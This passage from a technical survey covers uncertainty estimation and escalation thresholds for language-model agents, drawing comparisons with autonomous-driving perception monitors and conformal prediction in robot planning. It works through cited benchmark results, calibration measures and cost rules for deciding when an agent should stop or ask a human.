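For the third estimate, the software makes a new query that shows the model the request, the directory's reply and the proposed call, and asks whether the call is correct. It then reads off the probability of the token "True", say 40%.

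A random pick among three Alices is right one time in three, so the "True" query's 40% is close and the other two estimates are far too high. Token probabilities and agreement measure how consistently the model chooses employee 1147, which it might do only because that employee is listed first. The "True" query asks the model to judge that choice. However, these figures are invented, and on Ye and colleagues' real calls the "True" query had an AUROC of only 0.68.

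Even an imperfect uncertainty score can be useful. When Ye and colleagues dropped the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on their hardest set of solvable requests rose from 79% to 86%.

Sampling takes a lot of computation in long tasks, since ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations. Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same rows, while the same query can return different results after the data changes. An agent also can't safely repeat a whole trajectory that sends an email or deletes a file, whereas a car can run one camera frame through five networks without affecting the road.

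### From steps to a trajectory

Suppose each of two steps succeeds in 90 out of 100 trajectories. If both steps fail in the same ten trajectories, 90 trajectories succeed. If they fail in different ones, 80 do. The general formula for two steps with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> is

P(both succeed) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

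where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. Here it comes to 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*. An agent that states 90% at each step is perfectly calibrated step by step in all these cases, but multiplying its two figures gives the right answer only if *ρ* is zero.

The range of possible success rates for a whole trajectory widens with more steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, 67% of trajectories succeed when errors are independent, 98% when the errors all fall in the same trajectories, and only 60% when no trajectory has more than one error. Lin and colleagues prove that per-step rates don't determine the trajectory's rate, using an example in which one coin toss decides two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%, but the true rate is 50% if both steps need heads and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

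Multiplying the success probabilities of an agent's steps is exact if each probability is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. This still assumes that one failed step ruins the trajectory, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. If a step instead counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards, the probabilities combine correctly, but nobody can observe whether a step meets that definition while the agent is working.

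In practice, steps can depend strongly on each other. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build a software feature in 2 to 10 stages, each on top of the agent's own earlier code. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and nobody told them when a stage had failed. Code for a new stage passed hidden tests of the new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap was almost as large (72.6% against 29.0%) between agents at the same stage of the same task, so hard tasks alone don't explain it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

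Several simple methods turn step scores into one score for the trajectory. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last score, the lowest or the average. If the agent gives 99% to the directory search, 60% to its choice of Alice and 98% to the unlocking call, the last score is 98%, which doesn't reflect the agent's doubt about choosing Alice. The lowest is 60%, the average is 86%, and multiplying all three gives 58%.

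Other methods learn or model how steps are connected. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities from every step, whereas earlier approaches typically used only those from the final action. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that gives more weight to pivotal steps and another that separates a step's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier steps.

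### Uncertainty from tools and users

Suppose the directory is out of date and lists only one Alice Smith, who left the company last year. The agent has no reason to doubt the match, and all five estimates could show high confidence in the wrong person. Lin and colleagues stress that calibration or averaging applied to the model cannot measure this uncertainty, because it comes from the tool. The agent may be able to reduce it by checking a second source. If the instruction is ambiguous, only the user can clarify it.

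A bad reply can even raise confidence. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, observes that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading result, which then makes the next step look more certain than it is. Mao plans to track confidence across a trajectory and lower it when a tool's reply contradicts the model's expectation:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = *δ* *r<sub>t</sub>* + (1 − *δ*) *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> *γ*

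Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the raw confidence in the current step, *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the running score from the previous step, and *δ* sets the balance between them. The software sorts replies into types such as success, partial result and error. The discount *γ* is the probability the model had assigned to the type of reply that arrived.

With *δ* at 0.4 and both confidences at 90%, an error to which the model assigned a 5% probability lowers the score to 39%. A success to which it assigned a 90% probability also lowers the score, to 85%. If such successes continued, the score would gradually fall to 78% although nothing had gone wrong. The outdated directory would hardly affect the score, since its reply is well formed and counts as a success.

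Mao also wants to score planning, tool choice and argument choice separately, and to label each step by type, such as retrieval or calculation. Software could then search for warning patterns, such as falling confidence across several retrieval steps. Mao has results for the underlying method on reasoning problems, but none yet for agents.

### Stated confidence compared with the step number

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared each forecast with the final outcome using what they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which is ECE with every step counted as a separate case.

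The experiments used two kinds of task. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps. In ALFWorld, it does chores in a simulated household described in text, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions, taking 3.2 steps on average. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes, averaging 33.5 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B played 416, averaging 38.3.

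The comparison included a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Each cell gives TC-ECE (lower is better), followed by AUROC.

| Estimate | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.125; 0.591 | 0.209; 0.533 | 0.650; 0.293 |
| Stated forecast, recalibrated | 0.028; 0.588 | 0.008; 0.549 | below 0.001; 0.498 |
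| Product of step confidences | 0.084; 0.630 | 0.193; 0.732 | 0.093; 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046; 0.562 | 0.021; 0.755 | 0.009; 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was a much better predictor than the stated forecast on both measures. Successful episodes finish early while failing ones run towards the limit, so an agent still working after 40 steps will probably fail. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is worse than chance, meaning it was more likely to fail when it forecast a higher chance of success.

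Lin and colleagues had fitted the baseline to trajectories with known outcomes, which gave it an advantage, so they used known outcomes to recalibrate the stated forecasts too. This fixed the calibration but could not fix the ranking. Llama's recalibrated forecast was nearly constant at about 11%, the share of all its steps that came from successful episodes. It was therefore almost perfectly calibrated, but useless for a gate because it barely differed between successful and failed episodes.

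On HotpotQA, the stated forecast ranked trajectories slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A fourth test used the same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose trajectories were so short that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated forecast ranked them better than the step number, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, twice that of the smaller Qwen model.

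*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same ALFWorld task, which removes differences in task difficulty. The step number alone predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.683 for two Qwen2.5 models, compared with 0.651 and 0.653 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had higher AUROCs across different tasks, at 0.884 and 0.741. It seems to reflect which tasks are hard more than which attempts are failing.

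TC-ECE also has a weakness, because errors at different steps can cancel out. Suppose 90% of trajectories succeed when the agent forecasts 70% at an early step, but only 50% succeed when it forecasts 70% at a late step. If there are equal numbers of both, TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast at a given step minus the success rate among trajectories that reached that step. Positive values mean overconfidence.

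| Agent and task | Overall success | Early gap, points | Late gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their trajectories, when a warning would be most useful for gating. Averaging can hide this overconfidence even after recalibration, which lowered Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE to an apparently excellent 0.028 but left its late calibration gaps almost unchanged. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts, and the evidence from long tasks comes from small open models.

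ALFWorld has a built-in planner that can tell whether an action moved the agent further from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could also label individual steps. The first error came about a third of the way through an episode for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents' confidence in that action was about 85%. They later recovered from the error in roughly 60% of these episodes, but completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) of them, because they had used too many steps.

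The step labels also show that Qwen's errors clustered in the same trajectories, so multiplying its success rates at each step underestimates how often it avoids errors. The product for the first 20 steps is 49%, but 62% of trajectories got that far without an error. After 50 steps, the figures are 14% and 27%. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can still give too high an estimate, because the agent may be overconfident at each step. In a separate test with chains of four questions, this overconfidence affected the result about ten times as much as dependence between steps.

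### Predicted and actual success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
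|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the models' estimates and may have made them worse. AUROC was lower for all three models, though the differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. A plausible solution may draw the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't confirm the name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a neat solution, but the solution failed.

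Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though again not conclusively. For GPT, the new prompt only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, which simple recalibration could do better. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Estimates fell during the work. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much for successes as for failures. This looks like the opposite of the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found, but the methods differ. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer to look for signs of confusion, and they measured progress as a fraction of each trajectory. Lin and colleagues asked the working agent itself, and they measured progress in steps, so their late forecasts came mostly from failing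 trajectories.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents after every tool call on 499 programming tasks how likely they were to succeed. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, which a better decision rule would not have fixed.

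### What can serve as a second sensor

A language model agent can estimate its uncertainty from token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated samples. These all come from the same model, so by default the agent lacks the kind of cross-check a car gets by comparing its camera with its lidar. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model can repeatedly produce the same wrong code and describe it with steady confidence.

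Tests can help an agent estimate its uncertainty, depending on who writes them. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agent's own tests added almost no information. An agent that has misread the specification can build the same mistake into its code and its tests, much as five networks trained on the same faulty labels can all miss the same pedestrian. When the agent's own tests failed, it blamed an unrelated or older problem in 87.5% of cases, and had checked that explanation against the original code in only 7.2% of them.

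Checks on types and names are narrower, but they don't depend on the agent's judgement. About 18% of the stages that failed the hidden tests failed because the tests would not compile with the agent's code. The most common cause was mismatched interfaces, such as missing functions and wrong parameter types. Many of the missing names were in the specification, so software could have checked the code for them before the agent moved on.

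When an agent changes records, software can inspect the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test environment that compares the final state of the database with the expected one and passes the agent only if it made every required change and no others. Test designers can write down the expected state in advance, but an operator often can't. In the Alice errand, a check could confirm that exactly one Alice Smith gained delivery access and that no other record changed, but not that she was the Alice the user meant.

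## How an uncertainty estimate becomes a decision to stop or carry on

Suppose the agent on the Alice errand estimates a 90% chance that it has found the right employee. Whether it should unlock the door depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much trouble it would be to ask someone, and how often that person is wrong.

The classic rule for such decisions comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best policy for a machine that may refuse to classify an input. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs *c*, the machine should refuse, in the notation of *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), whenever

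max<sub>z</sub> *η<sub>z</sub>*(*x*) ≤ 1 − *c*

Here *η<sub>z</sub>*(*x*) is the probability of class *z* for input *x*. If *c* is 0.2, the machine classifies the input only when the most probable class has a probability above 80%.

When an agent refuses to act, the case usually goes to a reviewer, who takes time and also makes mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action is right, *L* the cost of an error, *h* the cost of a review and *r* the reviewer's error rate. The agent should escalate when acting has the higher expected cost:

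(1 − *p*)*L* > *h* + *rL*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *r* − *h*/*L*

Suppose letting in the wrong person costs 200, a review costs 5, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. The agent should then act without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − 0.02 − 5/200 = 95.5%, so at 90% it should ask. If an error cost only 10, the threshold would be 48% and the agent should go ahead. If an error cost a million, the threshold would rise only to just under 98%, because asking can't help an agent that is more reliable than its reviewer. Asking before every payment at 99.9% confidence therefore makes sense only if the reviewer is wrong less than once in a thousand cases, or if the operator doubts the 99.9%.

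There is often good reason to doubt an agent's stated confidence. Suppose the agent states 98% but is right only 90% of the time in such cases. It acts, because 98% is above the threshold. If an error means a loss of 200, the expected loss from acting is 0.10 × 200 = 20. With a review, which adds a fixed loss of 5 but leaves only a 2% chance of error, the expected loss would have been 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 9.

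A calibration error matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. When the threshold is 80%, a probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. One remedy for the errors that do matter is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes this after showing that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. An agent that is overconfident about names but not about dates would then need a higher score to act on a name than on a date.

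### The thresholds that language models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use the same rule with a reviewer who is never wrong. They prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. In the example above, an agent that is 8 points overconfident acts on every case with a true probability above 87.5%. An agent that is 8 points underconfident never acts, because it estimates even a certain success at 92%.

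DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured the thresholds of eight language models. The four main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model made a prediction, was shown it again, and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases. For example, lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

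The prompts in this first test did not mention costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. The last column gives the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be optimal.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
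| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The thresholds over 100% come from fitting a straight line to each model's escalation rates. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a very different gate even with the same prompt.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' own confidence by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and measuring how often each model escalated. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated confidence of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on loans and overconfident by as much as 27 points on toxic comments, so no single threshold would suit both tasks.

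In another test, the prompt stated that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for answering. This information alone barely raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions, from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model could also reason at length, the share rose to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 64.7% to 75.8% with the information alone, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well.

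Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on written-out cost calculations brought its share of right decisions close to 100%, even on the film task, which was not in its training data. The model learned the arithmetic but still had no good estimate of accuracy, so the prompt had to supply one. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right at the four-to-one ratio.

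The fifth domain was autonomous driving, but it covered only moral dilemmas, such as whether a car should swerve to save pedestrians if doing so would kill its passengers. Six models predicted which group people had chosen to save. They escalated 68% to 98% of cases with the accuracy figure and 71% to 100% without it. Escalating this often is reasonable when people disagree about the right answer, but a car in that situation would have no time to ask, so these results are of little use for deciding how a gate should work on the road.

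### False alarms at ten checks a second

A car has to keep checking for danger, while an agent may face only one risky decision in a task. Suppose a car's perception monitor runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour and raises 3.6 false alarms on average. If a dangerous perception failure occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor catches every one, 360 of every 361 alarms are false.

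*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) classes some perception errors as affecting comfort rather than safety, because they might only cause unnecessary braking or evasive manoeuvres. But few passengers would tolerate 3.6 of these an hour, and sudden braking can also endanger the car behind.

Requiring three alarms in a row prevents some needless stops, but the glare or spray that causes one false alarm is usually still there in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, 64% of them last for at least three frames, and the car still stops needlessly 2.3 times an hour. If errors in successive frames were independent, it would do so about once in 3,200 years of continuous driving. Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response to a real hazard by 0.2 seconds, or about 3 metres at 50 km/h.

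*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) treats perception errors as a time series. It models missed detections as a chain that switches between two states, "detected" and "missed". Its two parameters are the share of time spent in each state and the average time before a switch.

Two detectors can both miss the vehicle ahead 10% of the time, but one may lose it for much longer at a stretch. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres during a 0.1-second gap and 42 metres during a 3-second gap. Piazzoni and colleagues fed such gaps into Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They argue that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error that standard accuracy measures capture.

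How long errors persist also depends on conditions. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, so the car misjudges that vehicle's speed and makes a dangerous left turn. Rain or snow can cause such repeated errors, so an engineer who measured the 80% above in dry weather would have to measure it again in wet weather.

### Triggering on risk to the planned path

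Many perception failures are irrelevant to where the car is going. Missing a parked car is dangerous if it is in the planned path but harmless if it is in a side street. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a trigger that responds only to failures that make the plan more dangerous.

A monitor first detects a perception error, such as an obstacle that appears in the radar data but that the camera missed. The software then constructs a plausible alternative scene, here with the obstacle added. Finally, a prediction model generates possible futures for both scenes, and a cost function scores how dangerous each future is, for example by the time left before a collision.

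Let *A* be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in the alternative scene. The limit *θ* is set so that a share *s* of the perceived futures stays below it. The relative scenario risk is

*R* = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

In words, it is the probability that the alternative scene is too dangerous when the perceived scene is not. The exact value depends on how the two costs are related, which separate samples from each scene can't show. Antonante and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest values that *R* could have. Slightly simplified, the lower bound is

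*R* ≥ 1 − (*F<sub>B</sub>*(*θ*) + *ε*) / *s*

where *F<sub>B</sub>*(*θ*) is the share of sampled alternative futures that stay below the limit and *ε* is a margin for sampling error, about 0.04 with 1,000 samples. The car triggers a safety manoeuvre when this bound passes 0.9. Suppose *s* is 0.9. If 2% of the alternative futures stay below the limit, the bound is 1 − 0.06/0.9 = 0.93, and the car triggers. If 20% do, the bound is 0.73, and the car carries on.

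Because the alarm uses a lower bound on the risk, uncertainty about the risk makes the system more likely to carry on. With fewer samples, *ε* grows and the alarm becomes harder to set off. This helps to avoid needless stops, but an uncertainty gate normally stops when in doubt.

Antonante and colleagues tested the trigger in 100 hand-designed simulated scenarios, 24 of which ended in a collision. The best version caught 22 of these and raised 5 false alarms in the other 76. Its alarms came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, with a median of 3.0. A more cautious method, which assumes all road users are trying to collide, caught 23 but raised false alarms in about 71 of the 76 harmless scenarios.

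The best-performing version used *s* = 0.99. With 1,000 samples, the published formula can't give a lower bound above zero at that setting (that would take about 15,000), so the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this version. The experiment also assumed that the first two stages had worked, since its alternative scenes were the simulator's true scenes with small random errors added. On the road, a car that hasn't detected the failure has no alternative scene to compare.

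### Envelopes that widen with uncertainty

A car can also respond to uncertainty gradually. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for the distances a self-driving car must keep so that engineers can prove it safe. The space these formulas require is called a safety envelope. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, enlarge the envelope until

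P(true envelope > applied envelope) ≤ risk threshold

The true envelope is the one the car would calculate if it could observe everything perfectly. Suppose the best estimate of the gap the car must keep from the vehicle ahead is 30 metres, with normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Gap for a 5% risk | Gap for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres (clear weather) | 36.6 metres | 42.4 metres |
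| 8 metres (fog) | 43.2 metres | 54.7 metres |

Because there is no sudden switch, a brief jump in the uncertainty estimate makes the car lose a few metres of progress instead of stopping. The planner that Peng and colleagues tested works similarly, keeping further from objects with high entropy. Bernhard and colleagues could adjust the balance between safety and performance in a simulated motorway merge by changing the risk threshold.

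*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes another extension of RSS, which uses perception confidence as a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. For example, if there is a 99% chance that the true scene is among those the car is considering, an action that is safe in all of them has at least a 99% chance of being safe.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues against putting statistical distributions into the RSS equations, because this could undo much of the benefit of a formal proof. It instead splits the operational design domain into small subdivisions, so the uncertainty is about whether the car has picked the right one, such as a wet road rather than an icy one. The proof still holds within each subdivision, but the car must again make a discrete choice that can be wrong. The paper also warns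 that uncertainty makes it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much.

Neither approach puts an envelope around a pedestrian whom the car has not detected.

### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks for help

The cost rule needs a probability that the operator can trust. Conformal prediction needs only a score and a set of examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

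1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option that is not on the list.
2. The model picks one of the letters, and the software reads off the probability of each.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right option in *N* example scenarios. The software gives each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option.
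4. The software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the error rate the user will accept. This score is *q*.
5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose that, in nine examples, the model gave the right option probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Each example's score is one minus that probability. For an accepted error rate of 20%, the software uses the eighth-lowest score as the cutoff, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.7, so the software keeps options with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the software keeps both and the robot asks which to take. If it gives them 75% and 15%, the software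 keeps only the plastic bowl and the robot takes it.

This works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It lands in the first eight places 80% of the time, and the right option is then in the set. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but a worse model leads to more requests for help. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards options D and E. It still reached the target, but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

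For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest probability that the right option had at any step. They then use the same cut-off at every step. This approach avoids assuming that the steps are independent. The table shows their results with PaLM-2L on real robots.

| | Kitchen tasks, one step | Sorting food, several steps |
|---|---|---|
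| Target for right plans | 85% | 75% |
| Right plans | 87% | 76% |
| Tasks completed | 76% | 74% |
| Trials with a request for help | 67% | 92% |
| Right plans without any help | 62% | 41% |

The guarantee covers only the plan, so the kitchen robot could beat its target and still complete only 76% of its tasks. It also holds only if people always give the right answer and new scenarios resemble the examples. In the sorting task, meeting it required asking for help in nearly every trial.

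The target is also an average over all scenarios. In the Alice errand, the model might give 80% to employee 1147 only because that employee is first on the list. With a cut-off of 30%, the set contains one option, and the agent unlocks the door without asking. The guarantee still holds as long as such errors stay within the accepted rate, even if they all occur in the ambiguous requests where a question would have helped most.

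Later work applies the idea to whole runs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates a perception monitor that a robot consults at every time step. The method it adapts could certify only a single check, but the new version triggers with high probability if perception fails at any point in a run, and is designed to keep false alarms low. Calibration requires example runs with known perception errors. These runs depend on the controller as well as the environment, so engineers who change the controller may have to calibrate again.

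*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the approach to language model agents. It treats a complete trajectory, with all its tool calls, as one example, and chooses a threshold that limits the average loss per trajectory. Steps within a trajectory can depend on one another as long as the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It scores a trajectory's risk as 1 minus the product of the steps' chances of going well. Checking only the final answer can miss risk that builds up over several steps, because the answer may look acceptable even when the searches behind it went wrong.

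### Stopping partway through a task

An agent can hand over at any step, so its partial progress affects the decision, as Lin and colleagues point out. Optimal stopping theory deals with such problems. At each step, the agent can stop or put in a little more effort to find out how the task is going.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this theory to a small model that can hand over to a stronger one. Let *q* be the stronger model's success rate, *γ* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of an error and *κ* the cost of each further step. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should hand over at step *t* of *T* when its estimated chance of success is below

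*τ<sub>t</sub>* = *q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

At the last step, this is the cost rule with *q* in place of 1 − *r* and *γ* in place of *h*. The earlier numbers give the same threshold of 95.5%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task because finishing without help also costs money. With 50 steps left at 0.1 each, it is 98%.

This comparison leaves out the option of continuing for one more step and deciding then. The full solution works backwards from the end of the task. If *b* is the current estimate, the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards is

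*V<sub>t</sub>*(*b*) = min{ *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*, *κ* + E[*V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>] }

Suppose the agent's work has an estimated 90% chance of being right. Handing over carries a loss of 9 and finishing alone carries an expected loss of 20, so under the simple rule the agent hands over. Now suppose the agent can first run a test that adds a loss of 1 and shows for certain whether the work is right. There is a 90% chance that the work passes and the agent finishes with no further loss. Otherwise the agent hands over, for a loss of 9. The expected loss with the test is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, compared with 9 for handing over at once. The average estimate after the test is still 90%, but the agent can now finish when the work is good and hand over when it is bad.

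Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold, which can change from step to step, and that the loss from using an imperfect estimate depends on how badly calibrated it is. The proofs assume that, for a given outcome, the signals from different steps are independent. That is doubtful because an agent's errors tend to carry over from one step to the next, as a car's do between frames.

A first test used two coding models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Handing over partway through an answer gave better results than deciding after the answer was complete, at equal cost. However, the test used a constant threshold, so it did not evaluate the backward calculation.

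Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (*Knowing When to Quit*, 2026) study a similar rule for long chains of reasoning, in which the model abandons an attempt as soon as its estimated chance of success falls below the value of the fallback. They prove that, with a perfect estimate, this rule does at least as well as deciding at one fixed point whether to stop, provided attempts that look hopeless don't recover before that point.

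A small classifier makes the estimate from the model's internal values. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 solved 16%. When 90% of attempts were abandoned under the rule, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. For Qwen2.5, which solved 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%. Mathematics suits this approach because abandoning an attempt has no side effects, whereas an agent that stops halfway through updating a database may leave it worse than before.

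### Likely failure and the benefit of stepping in

The cost rule assumes that review is equally reliable in every case, but a request that confuses the agent may also confuse the reviewer. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 200 = 20. With a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time, escalating costs 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 9, which saves 11. But if the reviewer is wrong 8% of the time on requests that confuse the agent, escalating them costs 5 + 0.08 × 200 = 21, slightly more than acting.

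Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They used 1,864 trajectories from agents built on two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The agents wrote code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld), did household chores (ALFWorld) or shopped online (WebShop). Li and colleagues replayed each trajectory up to a given step, intervened once, and let the agent run to the end. They repeated this with each of four interventions at every step except the last, producing about 82,000 continuations.

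In the first intervention, the agent reflects on its progress towards the goal. In the second, a critic checks the work so far in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected action. In the third, a stronger model writes the next action. The fourth gives the agent a diagnosis and advice based on a list of common failures from earlier runs. The benefit of each intervention is the change it makes to the final score. This change can only be zero or negative for a trajectory that had already succeeded.

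Uncertainty was moderately useful for predicting which trajectories would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. At that level, a gate will also interrupt many runs that were going well. When applied at a random step, all four interventions lowered the scores of successful AppWorld runs, by up to 0.14 points out of 1 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

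Uncertainty scores were poor at identifying which step to correct. The scores that best detected failing trajectories were no better than others at finding the steps where advice helped, and for Qwen they tended to be worse. Asking the model whether its own action was correct identified these steps most consistently, although it was among the weakest methods for predicting failure. Even so, the resulting score's median correlation with the measured benefit of advice across the steps of a trajectory was only 0.15.

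The agent's first mistake was also a poor guide to when to intervene. In trajectories that an intervention could rescue, the first step a judge marked as wrong was typically in the last third, while the best step for intervening was in the middle. By the time the mistake is visible, the agent may have too few steps left to recover. The best step also differed greatly among the four interventions, so there is no single right moment in a trajectory that a better uncertainty score could find.

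The expected benefit of an intervention that either rescues a run, breaks it or changes nothing is

P(fail) × P(rescue | fail) − P(succeed) × P(break | succeed)

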